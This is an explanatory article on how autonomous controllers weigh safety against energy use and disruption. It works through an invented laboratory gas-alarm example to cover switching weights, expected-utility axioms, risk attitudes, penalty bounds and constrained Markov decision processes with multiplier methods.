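# Safety, energy and disruption in one utility function: how autonomous controllers trade them off

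## How one weighted utility function picks an action

A utility function gives every available action a number, and the system takes the action with the highest one. The idea comes from economics. Daniel Bernoulli used it in the eighteenth century to describe how the worth of a gain depends on what a person already owns, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it a set of axioms in 1944, and later authors extended it to decisions with many consequences at once. Control engineers came to it late. *Development of a First-of-a-Kind Deterministic Decision-Making Tool for Supervisory Control System* (Cetiner, Kisner and colleagues, 2015) recounts this history and gives automated driving as the recent exception. In 2011 a BMW team tested a system on a public freeway that computed a utility for each lane and then checked the result against a set of traffic and safety rules. The paper's own design,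 from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, is a supervisory controller for a nuclear power plant that would choose among several ways of keeping the plant running after a fault.

A controller with one utility function has to compare consequences measured in different units, such as kilowatt-hours used, person-hours lost and expected injuries. Each measured consequence of an action is called an attribute. So that attributes in different units can be added, the designer gives each one a weight that converts its units into units of utility. The controller multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds the results. Parnell and Trainor (2009), in *Using the Swing Weight Matrix to Weight Multiple Objectives*, describe this additive model as the most common one for analyzing decisions with several objectives.

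The sum works like a shop bill, with each amount multiplied by its weight instead of a price. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives goods traded on an open market as a typical case where a linear function fits. Energy and staff time, which make up the function's resource terms, have market prices. The safety term counts expected harm to people, which has no market price, so someone has to choose its weight.

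### A gas alarm in a laboratory

The following example and its figures are invented. A controller runs the ventilation in a laboratory, and a gas alarm sounds. Based on past experience, there is a 5% chance that the leak is real. The controller can carry on as before, boost the exhaust fans, or evacuate the building.

| Action | Energy (kWh) | Person-hours lost | Expected injuries | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
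| Carry on | 20 | 0 | 0.10 | 20 + 0.10*w* |
| Boost the exhaust | 220 | 10 | 0.02 | 320 + 0.02*w* |
| Evacuate | 120 | 400 | 0.001 | 4,120 + 0.001*w* |

An expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the controller carries on, a real leak injures two people and a false alarm injures nobody, so the expected number of injuries is 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0, or 0.10. Boosting the exhaust cuts the harm from a real leak to 0.4 injuries on average, and evacuation cuts it to 0.02. The same calculation gives the other two entries in the column.

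The weights are 1 per kilowatt-hour, 10 per person-hour and *w* per expected injury, where *w* is not yet set. All three attributes are undesirable, so the utility is the negative of their weighted sum. The action with the highest utility is therefore the one with the lowest weighted sum.

Changing *w* can change the controller's action even when the gas, the fans and the people stay the same. With *w* at 1,000, the costs of carrying on, boosting the exhaust and clearing the building are 120, 340 and 4,121, so the controller chooses the lowest and carries on. With *w* at 10,000, the costs are 1,020, 520 and 4,130, so it boosts the exhaust. With *w* at 1,000,000, they are 100,020, 20,320 and 5,120, so it clears the building.

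The points where the choice changes follow from setting two costs equal. For carrying on against boosting:

20 + 0.10*w* = 320 + 0.02*w*, so 0.08*w* = 300 and *w* = 3,750.

For boosting against evacuating:

320 + 0.02*w* = 4,120 + 0.001*w*, so 0.019*w* = 3,800 and *w* = 200,000.

The controller therefore carries on below 3,750, boosts the exhaust between 3,750 and 200,000, and evacuates above that. These are the switching weights, the safety weights at which the preferred action changes from one option to another. For any pair of options in which the safer one uses more resources:

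switching weight = (resource cost of the safer option − resource cost of the riskier one) ÷ (expected harm of the riskier option − expected harm of the safer one)

With more than two options, the weight at which two have equal utility is a switching point only if no third option has higher utility there. Carrying on and evacuating have equal utility when *w* is about 41,400, but boosting has much higher utility than either at that weight, so the chosen action does not change.

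The formula also shows how precise a weight needs to be. Two managers who disagree over whether an injury should count for 10,000 or 100,000 will get the same action from the controller, because both numbers lie in the wide middle band. Parnell and Trainor report that this happens often in practice. They record the disagreement, test its effect on the result, and find that the preferred option stays the same. But raising the weight from 199,000 to 201,000 makes the controller empty the building. Because the action changes only at certain thresholds, a designer who raises a weight and sees no change has learned little about what raising it again will do.

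Engineers can also work backwards from required decisions to the weights. In 2015 the weights in the reactor design were still all identical, and Cetiner and colleagues proposed simulating the plant under many sets of weights and keeping only the sets that lead to the decisions an existing operating procedure requires. In the laboratory, a rule to boost the exhaust on a 5% alarm would allow any weight from 3,750 to 200,000. Narrowing that range much further would take several required decisions under different conditions.

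### What a weight means

Only the ratios between weights affect the choice, because multiplying all three weights by a hundred makes every option's weighted total a hundred times larger without changing the order of the options. Stating these ratios as trade-offs lets a manager agree with them or object. The ratio of 10 to 1 in the example means that the controller will use up to ten kilowatt-hours to avoid one person-hour of disruption. A safety weight of 10,000 means that it will use up to 10,000 kilowatt-hours, or accept up to 1,000 person-hours of disruption, to prevent one expected injury.

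The manager can't judge a weight of 10,000 without knowing its unit, per injury, and the unit of whatever it is traded against. If a technician switches the energy meter from kilowatt-hours to megawatt-hours and leaves the energy weight at 1, energy counts for a thousandth as much in the sum, and the first switching weight drops from 3,750 to about 1,250. *Position* (2025), a paper on training neural networks, argues against fixed penalties partly for this reason. A coefficient "has no meaning on its own" because the terms it balances may have different units, so engineers have no straightforward way to choose a starting value.

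The range of each attribute's scale causes a less obvious problem. Analysts commonly convert each attribute to a scale from worst to best before weighting it, then make the weights sum to one. Each weight represents the value of moving from the worst end of the scale to the best, so it depends on where the analyst set those ends.

Suppose the laboratory's designers give safety half the total weight, and energy and disruption a quarter each. They scale energy over 200 kilowatt-hours, disruption over 400 person-hours, and injuries from 0 to 0.10. A person-hour then counts as much as 0.5 kilowatt-hours, and an injury as much as 4,000. In equivalent kilowatt-hours, the total is 305 for boosting the exhaust, 324 for evacuating and 420 for carrying on, so the controller picks the lowest and boosts the exhaust. If a cautious colleague then extends the injury scale to 10 to allow for a disaster,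 safety nominally keeps half the weight, but an injury counts as only 40 kilowatt-hours and the controller carries on.

Parnell and Trainor use the term "swing weights" for weights that take an attribute's range into account. They contrast these with importance weights, which express how much someone prefers one attribute to another and which, in their view, have no mathematical definition. Their students say they understand swing weights but then return to intuitive importance when they do the exercise. In two experiments, Fischer (1995) found that when people stated directly how important an attribute was, their weights did not depend on its range, though in theory a wider range should have raised them.

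Equal weights still set trade-offs between the terms. In the reactor design, each of nine plant variables has its own minimum, maximum and curve, and with equal weights these alone determine how much a degree of coolant temperature counts relative to a metre of liquid level. In the laboratory, a weight of 1 on everything would make one injury count the same as one kilowatt-hour.

A designer who finds it distasteful to put a number on an injury can't avoid doing so by leaving out the safety weight, because that sets the weight to zero. The sum then includes only the resource costs of 20, 320 and 4,120, so the controller carries on. It would carry on even if the leak were certain or forty people were in the room, because the injuries would still be multiplied by zero.

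Part of a harm can drop out in the same way. In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani (2026) train a controller for a simulated truck and charge it 0.5 euros per kilowatt-hour of electricity, 50 euros per hour of driver time and 1,000 euros for a collision. A collision therefore costs as much as twenty hours of driver time. The 1,000 euros represents the own-risk payment, the share of an insurance claim that the owner pays, so an injury to someone in another car counts only as far as that payment reflects it. The figure is reasonable for a study of operating costs, and users can shift the balance between the objectives afterwards, but it should not be taken as the value of avoiding a crash.

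Who picks the weight also matters. Hayes and colleagues object to the usual practice, in which an engineer writes one reward function, watches the behaviour and adjusts the rewards until it looks acceptable. The engineer is then guessing the preferences of the people who ought to decide, and a single total makes the guess hard to find afterwards. In the laboratory with *w* at 10,000, boosting scores 500 higher than carrying on. An operator learns more from seeing that boosting uses 300 more in resources and lowers expected harm by 800.

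### From one choice to a policy

A real ventilation controller would choose again every few seconds, and each choice would affect the next, since an hour of boosted exhaust leaves less gas in the room. Designers therefore look for a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each state. To compare policies, they add up the weighted costs over time, usually shrinking later costs by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A cost *k* steps ahead is multiplied by the discount factor to the power *k*. With a factor near 0, the controller's choices depend only on costs in the near future, while with a factor near 1 they also depend on costs in the long run (Meyer, Rungger and colleagues, 2017, *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers*).

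The discount factor changes how much a future harm counts in the controller's decision. Pathare and colleagues use 0.98, with steps of one second for most actions. A collision penalty of 1,000 then counts for about 364 when the collision is fifty steps ahead and about 133 when it is a hundred steps ahead. If the laboratory spends its energy and staff time immediately but the injuries would come fifty steps later, the same factor raises the first switching weight from 3,750 to about 10,300. The discount factor also affects resource costs. In Meyer and colleagues' simulations of a building's heating and ventilation and of a cart balancing a pole, long-run costs under the best discount factor differed by up to fifty times from those under values that earlier work had proposed.

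Some comparisons need no weights. An option is Pareto-efficient if no other option beats it on one attribute without being worse on another. All three laboratory actions are Pareto-efficient. Carrying on uses the least energy and time, evacuation does the least harm, and boosting causes fewer injuries than carrying on and far less disruption than evacuation. A badly tuned boost that used more energy (300 kilowatt-hours) for the same 10 person-hours and 0.02 injuries as the ordinary boost would not be Pareto-efficient, and no set of positive weights would select it.

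A weighted sum cannot select every Pareto-efficient action, even if the designer can choose any positive weights. For example, suppose a fourth option, partial evacuation, uses 150 kilowatt-hours, loses 285 person-hours and leaves 0.015 expected injuries. None of the three original actions is better on every count, so it is Pareto-efficient. But choosing among those three at random, with a 10% chance of carrying on, 20% of boosting and 70% of evacuating, averages 130 kilowatt-hours, 282 person-hours and 0.0147 injuries, which is lower on every count. This means that for any positive weights, at least one of the three has a lower weighted sum than partial evacuation, so the controller will never choose partial evacuation. A manager might well prefer it to a random choice among the other three.

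Two other devices can be used alongside weights. The first is a penalty, a fixed amount subtracted from utility when the system reaches an unsafe state. Because the penalty is part of the sum, a large enough gain elsewhere in the sum can outweigh it. Suppose the unsafe state is gas above the toxic limit in an occupied room, with a 5% chance if the controller carries on and 1% if it boosts the exhaust. With a penalty of 5,000 in place of the weight on injuries, carrying on lowers expected utility by 20 + 250 = 270, and boosting lowers it by 320 + 50 = 370. The controller therefore carries on, and would do so for any penalty below 7,500.

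A constraint is a limit that an action must meet before its other merits are compared. A limit of 0.05 expected injuries rules out "carry on", whatever electricity costs, and the controller then picks the cheaper of the remaining two options, which is to boost. Somebody still has to choose the limit, and a limit of 0.01 would force an evacuation. Meyer and colleagues' heating and ventilation controller first removes every action that could take the building out of its safe range, then minimises cost among the rest. Before comparing utilities, the controller in the reactor design likewise drops any option that crosses the plant's automatic shutdown limits in simulation. Pathare and colleagues combine a penalty for collisions with a constraint, a filter that blocks lane changes when there isn't enough room.

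Some engineers and theorists keep safety inside a single utility function and focus on choosing the right weights, while others treat it as a constraint instead. Others give safety strict priority, comparing options on resources only when they are equally safe, or use a separate safety system that can overrule the optimiser.

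## The case for one utility function with the right weights

Engineers who keep safety inside a single utility function can appeal to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. According to the theorem, anyone whose ranking of risky options meets a few conditions ranks them as if by the expected value of a single number. A designer who rejects the single number therefore has to give up at least one of the conditions, and defenders of the single utility function think each is hard to give up.

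### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, meaning options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. Carrying on during the laboratory's gas alarm is a lottery with a 5% chance of two injuries and a 95% chance of an ordinary evening. "Known" is a loose word here: according to Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, it is enough that the decision-maker finds it suitable to act as if she knew the probabilities. The four axioms are:

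- Completeness: of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then mixing both with the same chance of some third lottery leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C, with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, is exactly as good as B.

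If a ranking of lotteries meets all four conditions, every outcome can be given a utility so that one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The decision-maker can choose the scale's zero and unit, and the ranking determines the rest.

The proof also shows how to find the numbers. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between is compared with a gamble between the best and the worst. Its utility is the chance of the best outcome that makes the gamble exactly as good as having the middle outcome for certain. If the laboratory's manager finds a needless evacuation exactly as bad as a 1% chance of one injury and a 99% chance of an ordinary evening (the figures are invented), the evacuation has a utility of 0.99, and an injury counts a hundred times as much as an evacuation. Evacuating uses 4,100 more in resources than carrying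 on, so the manager's judgment implies a safety weight of about 410,000.

Three of the axioms look easy to accept for a machine. Stefánsson quotes Robert Aumann's complaint that completeness requires people to compare options they will never face, and Itzhak Gilboa's reply that some choice has to be made anyway. The reply is stronger for a controller, because it does something in every state, even if it only leaves the fans alone. A controller that broke transitivity could switch from carrying on to boosting, from boosting to evacuating and from evacuating back to carrying on, losing something each time. Independence covers cases such as a 30% chance of a power cut that will empty the building whatever the controller does. Because every option shares that chance, it gives no reason to rank them differently.

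The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility "the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality" and lists four challenges to it: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. At least the first two apply directly to safety, because someone who thinks that a life has infinite value, or that no exchange rate between lives and electricity makes sense, will not accept the theory's axioms for trading safety against energy.

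The theorem supports having one utility function, but it doesn't help in choosing good weights, since a controller that counts an injury as equal to one kilowatt-hour satisfies all four axioms. It also doesn't show that the function is a weighted sum. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of both an injury and an evacuation or of neither, and a second gives an even chance of an injury alone or an evacuation alone. A weighted sum ranks the two gambles equally, because each attribute has the same expected value in both. A manager who thinks that an injury during an evacuation is especially bad needs a function with an extra term. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when a plain sum is enough in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, the standard textbook on decisions with several attributes.

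### Why defenders accept continuity

Most of the dispute over safety is about the continuity axiom, which implies that no outcome is so bad that a person should refuse every gamble that might lead to it, however small the chance. In 1957 Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa asked whether there is any probability of death that someone should accept for a chance of £10. Many people think there isn't. Stefánsson replies that the same people would cross the street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and so accept a very small chance that a car will kill them. If crossing carries a one in 100 million risk of death (an invented figure), anyone who does it for £10 is trading money against risk at a rate of at most £1 billion per expected death.

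Engineers make the same trade whenever they finish a design. The laboratory's owner could have bought a second set of extraction fans but didn't. A road authority that sets any speed limit above walking pace accepts some deaths in exchange for shorter journeys. Defenders of a single utility function conclude that an exchange rate between harm and resources exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that writing it down makes it easier to debate.

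The hidden rate is easy to calculate in the laboratory example. Let *p* be the probability that the leak is real. Boosting the exhaust then costs 320 + 0.4*pw*, and evacuating costs 4,120 + 0.02*pw*. These are equal at *p* = 10,000/*w*, the indifference point, which is the probability of harm at which the function rates the riskier and safer options equally. A rule to evacuate above a 5% chance of a real leak therefore implies a weight of 200,000 per injury, even if its author never thought about weights. A 1% rule implies a weight of 1,000,000, and a 10% rule implies 100,000.

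Suppose one company runs two such laboratories, the first with the 1% rule and the second with the 10% rule. At a 2% alarm the first building evacuates, which uses 3,800 more than boosting and prevents 0.0076 expected injuries. At an 8% alarm the second building only boosts, although evacuating would prevent 0.0304 expected injuries for the same 3,800. Moving one evacuation from the first building to the second would prevent four times as much harm without using any more. Some swap like this is available whenever the two buildings use different rates, which defenders regard as the practical reason to have a single weight.

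This is a good argument against hidden and inconsistent rates, but a weaker one for applying the same rate everywhere. People's willingness to cross the street for £10 shows that they accept some small risks for small gains, as continuity requires. It doesn't show that they would accept a thousand times the risk for a thousand times the gain. Designers who give safety strict priority reject even continuity.

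### How analysts set the weights

An analyst finds swing weights by asking about moves between stated levels of each attribute. UK government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, calls swing weighting the critical element in exploring trade-offs between options. The method is routine in public administration. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) applies it to a fictional crisis response service and training centre.

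In the laboratory example (again with invented answers), the analyst writes down the worst and best levels for each attribute: 220 and 20 kilowatt-hours, 400 and 0 lost person-hours, and 0.10 and 0 expected injuries. She asks the manager to imagine an option with all three at their worst and choose the one he would most like to move to its best level. He chooses injuries, and she gives that move 100 points. He then judges that avoiding the 400 lost hours is worth 40 points and saving 200 kilowatt-hours is worth 2. Dividing the points by the ranges gives 1,000 points per injury, 0.1 per person-hour and 0.01 per kilowatt-hour. One person-hour therefore counts as much as 10 kilowatt-hours, and one injury as much as 100,000. With these weights, the controller boosts the exhaust at a 5% alarm.

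The manager may have gone back to rating importance in general, as Parnell and Trainor's students did, so the analyst should convert the points back into a trade-off and ask the manager whether he would really use up to 100,000 kilowatt-hours to prevent one injury.

For deaths, governments publish a figure called the value of a statistical life, which prices small reductions in risk spread over many people. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. It set the figure at $9.1 million for 2012 in its *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* (2013) and has since raised it with prices and real incomes. A controller that used the 2012 figure with 2025 electricity prices would underweight deaths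 by about a third.

Engineers can check their weights against an official figure. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, the manager's weight of 100,000 comes to $15,000 per injury, which may be reasonable for a mild gas exposure but is far too low if one injury in ten is fatal. At the same rate, an hour of a person's time is worth $1.50. That weight of 10 keeps the example's arithmetic simple, but in a real building it would be a mistake, and anyone on the staff could spot it once the weights were in dollars. The simulated truck in the last section was charged 1,000 euros for a collision. If one collision in a thousand killed somebody, the American figure would add about $14,200 to the cost of each.

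### Risk attitude and functions that bend

A weighted sum of expected injuries treats a certain injury to one person and a 1% chance of injuring a hundred people as equal. Many people don't, and the axioms don't require them to. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, measures every outcome *x* in one unit, such as dollars, and describes the decision-maker's risk attitude by the curvature of the utility function *U*:

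risk attitude = −*U*″(*x*) ÷ *U*′(*x*)

Risk aversion is zero when utility falls in a straight line as losses grow, and positive when it falls more and more steeply. A risk-averse decision-maker will accept a worse average outcome to avoid a gamble with a large possible loss.

Paté-Cornell holds that there is no "right" risk attitude and that a system should match the person it decides for. In her medical example, an AI system recommended a surgical test after a slightly unclear scan, and a patient less averse to that risk declined it. She was still free of cancer twenty-five years later, though a single outcome can't show whose attitude was better. For self-driving cars, Paté-Cornell imagines a knob that lets passengers set their own risk aversion, and worries about liability if a passenger sets it too low. Matching is harder there than in the medical case because pedestrians and other drivers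 bear part of the risk but can't adjust the setting.

Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, divide control methods into three overlapping groups. Risk-neutral methods minimise the average cost, worst-case methods minimise the cost of the most harmful outcome, and risk-averse methods lie between them. In their view, the main limitation of risk-neutral methods is that they ignore everything about the distribution of costs except the average. The table applies several rules from their survey to two invented hazards with the same expected harm.

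| Rule | 10% chance of 1 injury | 0.1% chance of 100 injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average plus variance | 0.19 | 10.09 |
| Exponential utility | 0.105 | 31.4 |
| Value-at-risk (1%) | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional value-at-risk (1%) | 1 | 10 |
| Worst case | 1 | 100 |

Variance measures how widely outcomes spread around the average. The exponential rule averages *e* to the power 0.1 × injuries and converts the result back into injuries, so that large accidents dominate. Value-at-risk at 1% is the smallest number of injuries that the outcome has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. The second hazard scores zero on this measure because its disaster has less than a 1% chance of happening. A designer who wants large accidents to count for more can therefore make them count for less by choosing value-at-risk. Conditional value-at-risk avoids this problem by averaging over the worst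 1% of cases.

Of the risk-averse rules in the table, only exponential utility is an expected utility, so a designer who uses one of the others can no longer cite the theorem. Some of the others also produce odd choices. For example, a controller that minimizes average harm plus three times the variance would choose a certain injury, which scores 1, over a 50% chance of the same injury, which scores 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 = 1.25.

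A related method, soft maximin, applies a steep curve to each attribute's score before adding, so that one very bad result outweighs several moderate ones while the others still count a little. A strict maximin rule judges an option only by its worst attribute. Suppose the laboratory's designers count energy in units of 100 kilowatt-hours, disruption in units of 100 person-hours and harm in units of 0.04 expected injuries. Carrying on then scores 0.2, 0 and 2.5, and boosting the exhaust scores 2.2, 0.1 and 0.5. Lower totals are better, and the plain sums are 2.7 and 2.8, so the controller carries on. If each score *x* becomes *eˣ* − 1, the sums are about 11.4 and 8.8, and the controller boosts the exhaust.

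Designers who use the curve still have to choose weights. If they count harm in units of 0.08 injuries, the bent sums are about 2.7 and 8.4, and the controller carries on again. The curve also magnifies a large loss of staff time, which is why evacuation scores about 56. To avoid that, designers can leave the resource terms straight and bend only the safety term, for example by squaring it. Since this version bends the expected number of injuries, the two hazards in the table still come out equal. To separate them, the designers would have to apply the curve to the injuries in each possible outcome and then average the results.

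### The large-penalty reply

Defenders of a single utility function argue that a large enough safety penalty outweighs every possible saving, because the savings are finite. They are responding to critics who object that some saving can always outweigh a finite penalty. In the last section, for example, a penalty of 5,000 for gas in an occupied room did not stop the controller from carrying on. The derivation below uses only elementary arithmetic and is not taken from a published source.

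Let resource costs lie between 0 and *c* at each step, and let *g* be the discount factor. The largest possible resource cost over all time is

*c* + *gc* + *g*²*c* + … = *c*/(1 − *g*)

A safe policy never pays the penalty, so its total cost is at most *c*/(1 − *g*). For an unsafe policy, take the probability of a first violation at each step, discount it by the number of steps, and add up the results. Suppose this discounted violation probability is at least *h* for every unsafe policy. With a penalty *P*, an unsafe policy costs at least *Ph*, even if it uses no resources at all. Every unsafe policy is therefore worse than any safe one whenever

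*P* > *c*/((1 − *g*)*h*)

With *c* = 1 and *g* = 0.99, the largest possible resource cost is 100. The penalty then must exceed 10,000 if *h* is 0.01, and 100 million if *h* is one in a million.

For a single decision in the laboratory, the bound is close to the exact switching point. Boosting leaves a 1% chance of gas in an occupied room. Suppose evacuating leaves none, because the room is empty. There are no later steps, so the bound is the largest resource cost, 4,120, divided by 0.01, or 412,000. The exact switching point is 3,800 ÷ 0.01 = 380,000. The bound is slightly higher because it ignores the resource cost of boosting.

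Engineers can also start from a tolerable risk and work back to the penalty. In *Stop at red?*, Lopez-Miguel (2023) does this for a self-driving car that could cut a trip from 51 minutes to 50 by running a red light, using invented figures rather than real traffic data. He takes a tolerated crash probability of five in a million from a risk matrix in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The car's utility for a trip is one divided by its length in minutes, so waiting lowers utility by 1/50 − 1/51, or about 0.00039. Dividing that by five in a million gives a penalty of about 78.4, and a lower tolerated probability would give a larger penalty.

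A penalty of 78.4 also means that a car will run the light whenever it estimates the chance of a crash at less than five in a million. If a large fleet did this a million times a day at just under that risk, there would be almost five crashes a day. A defender of the single function can answer that the fleet also saves a million minutes a day, and that a city unhappy with the exchange should raise the penalty. Lopez-Miguel points to a further problem that no fixed penalty solves: the chance of a crash depends on what other cars do, and if they all start running red lights, crossing on green becomes dangerous.

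### When a finite penalty guarantees safety

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a stronger result for systems without randomness. They divide a system's states into the viability kernel, from which some policy can avoid failure forever, and the rest, from which failure is certain whatever the controller does. A robot that has driven off a shelf is already outside the kernel, even though it hasn't broken yet. They assume that rewards are bounded and that every state outside the kernel leads to failure within some maximum time *T*. Under these assumptions, there is a finite threshold *p*\*. For any failure penalty above it, every optimal policy that starts inside the kernel stays there and earns as much as the best policy under an outright ban on failure.

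With time in discrete steps, the threshold is

*p*\* = [*R*ᵤ × (1 − *g*^(*T*+1))/(1 − *g*) + (*R*ₒᵤₜ − *R*ᵢₙ)/*g* − *V*ₘᵢₙ] ÷ *g*^*T*

Here *R*ᵤ is the highest reward per step in a doomed state, *R*ₒᵤₜ the highest reward for any step that doesn't stay within the kernel, *R*ᵢₙ the lowest reward for a step that does, and *V*ₘᵢₙ the lowest long-run value of any viable state under the best safe policy. Higher rewards in doomed states and lower rewards in safe ones both raise the threshold. Dividing by *g*^*T* makes the threshold grow exponentially with the time to failure, because a short-sighted controller heavily discounts a failure that comes long after the mistake.

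If a controller's rewards only penalize resource use, by between 0 and *c* per step, the reward is at most 0 in doomed states and at least −*c* in safe ones. The formula then simplifies to a threshold of at most *c*/((1 − *g*)*g*^(*T*+1)), which is the elementary bound with *g*^(*T*+1) in place of *h*. With *c* = 1 and *g* = 0.99, the bound is about 112 if failure follows within 10 steps of the point of no return, 276 within 100 steps and 2.3 million within 1,000. How far in the future the point of no return lies does not affect the threshold, because an optimal controller compares leaving the kernel with staying inside it whenever it gets the chance to leave.

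The paper's examples show the same dependence. In one, a robot on a shelf loses reward continuously until it reaches the far end, but gains reward while it falls. With the settings that Massiani and colleagues plot, the formula gives a penalty threshold of about 4.4 when the fall takes one unit of time and about 295 when it takes five. The other example is a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. If the reward is 1 at the target position and 0 elsewhere, any penalty above zero for failing is enough. If the satellite earns its reward anywhere near the target height, whatever its speed, the penalty has to reach 111. If it instead loses reward for high speed and thruster use, the penalty has to reach 136. A ventilation controller that loses reward for using electricity while the building is safe resembles this last case.

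The guarantee covers exact solutions, but Massiani and colleagues leave open whether it holds when a neural network approximates the value function, and very large penalties can also cause problems in training. The researchers prove the guarantee only for deterministic systems, where leaving the kernel always ends in failure. In a system with random disturbances, an unsafe policy may fail only once in a million runs, so the calculation must again include *h*.

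Both results also require a safe policy to exist. If safety means zero expected injuries, the laboratory has no safe policy, because even evacuation leaves 0.001 expected injuries. Raising the weight past 200,000 then gives no guarantee and only makes the controller accept larger losses on its other goals for smaller reductions in harm. If closing the laboratory for good lowered utility by 1,000,000 and halved the remaining harm, a weight above about 2 billion would make the controller close it. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge this restriction. When random disturbances mean that a controller can't be certain of avoiding failure from any state, they recommend a limit on risk and expect penalties to make the controller perform worse.

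A penalty for failure can't reliably reproduce a limit on the risk of failure, as a two-state example shows. The controller earns 1 by taking an action that leads to failure, the discount factor is 0.1, and the discounted risk of failure may be at most 0.01. The best permitted policy takes the risky action 10% of the time. With a penalty below 10, the optimal controller always takes it, and with a penalty above 10 it never does. At exactly 10, all policies score the same, so maximizing utility doesn't single out the best permitted policy.

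A separate problem is that the bound grows as *h* shrinks. If the fans have a continuous range of speeds and each small increase removes a little more risk, *h* has no smallest positive value and the bound gives no finite penalty. A finite penalty may still work if the savings shrink as fast as the risk does. Defenders can also deny that this is a defect, since continuity already commits them to accepting a small enough risk for a real saving.

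That answer is consistent, but it no longer guarantees that safety comes first. Suppose a controller's resources cost at most $1 per step, *g* = 0.99, and each violation causes one death. A penalty equal to the official US value of a statistical life, $14.2 million, rules out every policy with a discounted violation probability above about seven in a million. Below that, the controller may choose an unsafe policy if it saves enough money. Ruling out policies down to one in a million requires a penalty of $100 million, about seven times the official value, so the designer can no longer defend the weight simply by citing that value.

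## The case for making safety a constraint

Lopez-Miguel started with a tolerated crash probability of five in a million and converted it into a penalty for his self-driving car. Engineers who prefer constraints skip the conversion and set the tolerated risk directly as a limit. The controller then minimises resource use among the policies that stay within that limit, so it can't exceed the limit for any saving, however large.

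*Position* argues for using constraints to train neural networks whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. A limit of 0.015 expected injuries per alarm means the same thing in every building, while the effect of a weight of 200,000 depends on how much energy and disruption the alternatives there involve. Good weights also take longer to find. In one test, finding a coefficient that met a limit on a network's size took seven training runs, while a constrained method needs one.

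A constraint also makes it easier to hold a company accountable. If the company raises its limit from 0.001 to 0.02 expected injuries, anyone who reads the specification can see that it has accepted more harm. In the laboratory, lowering the safety weight from 250,000 to 150,000 has the same effect, because the controller then boosts the exhaust instead of evacuating. But that change can pass for routine tuning. *Position* concedes that a penalty may work better for mild preferences and for quantities with no clear threshold.

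### Constrained Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process, the standard model of repeated choice, the current state and the controller's action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, studies a controller that minimises one cost while keeping others below stated limits. For the laboratory, let *C*(π) be the expected resource cost of a policy π, *H*(π) its expected harm and *d* the limit on harm. The constrained and weighted problems are:

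Constrained: minimise *C*(π) subject to *H*(π) ≤ *d*

Weighted: minimise *C*(π) + *wH*(π)

A designer chooses a limit *d* for the constrained form or a weight *w* for the weighted form. Unlike in the weighted form, reducing harm further below the limit has no value in the constrained form. With a limit of 0.015 expected injuries, cutting them to 0.001 does not improve the controller's objective, even if it would take only one kilowatt-hour. A designer who wants such low-energy reductions can keep a weight on harm and add the limit.

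Researchers in simulated robotics often measure harm by counting violations. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) count one violation for each step in which a walking robot exceeds its speed limit, and allow an expected total of 5 per 1,000 steps.

### How a multiplier method computes the weight

Most methods for solving the constrained problem go through the weighted one. They use a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which puts a price on breaking the limit, and minimise

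*C*(π) + λ(*H*(π) − *d*)

While λ stays fixed, λ*d* is a constant and doesn't affect the choice of policy. This step is therefore an ordinary weighted problem with a safety weight of λ, and standard software can solve it, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. The method then compares the resulting harm with the limit and changes the weight:

new λ = λ + step size × (harm − *d*), or 0 if that would be negative

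Suppose, using invented numbers, that the laboratory's limit is an average of 0.05 expected injuries per alarm, every alarm has a 5% chance of being real, and the step size is 20,000. The weight starts at zero, so the controller carries on. Each time it does, expected harm exceeds the limit by 0.05 and the weight rises by 1,000. After four alarms the weight is 4,000, above the first switching weight of 3,750, so the controller boosts the exhaust at the fifth alarm. Expected harm is then 0.03 below the limit, so the weight falls by 600 to 3,400, and the controller carries on again at the sixth alarm.

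From then on, the weight moves between 3,200 and 4,600. The controller carries on at three of every eight alarms and boosts at the other five, for an average of exactly 0.05. Nobody had to guess the weight of 3,750. But the controller never settles on one action, and at those three alarms the people in the room face twice the limit.

Engineers have refined the method to make it more stable. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) updates the policy quickly and the weight slowly, so that the policy can adapt to the current weight. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) requires a minimum level of task success. An untrained robot can't meet this requirement, so the weight grows at the start, and large swings in it can destabilise learning. According to *CSPO* (2026), standard updates may also overshoot the limit and oscillate around it where small changes in the policy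 greatly affect harm.

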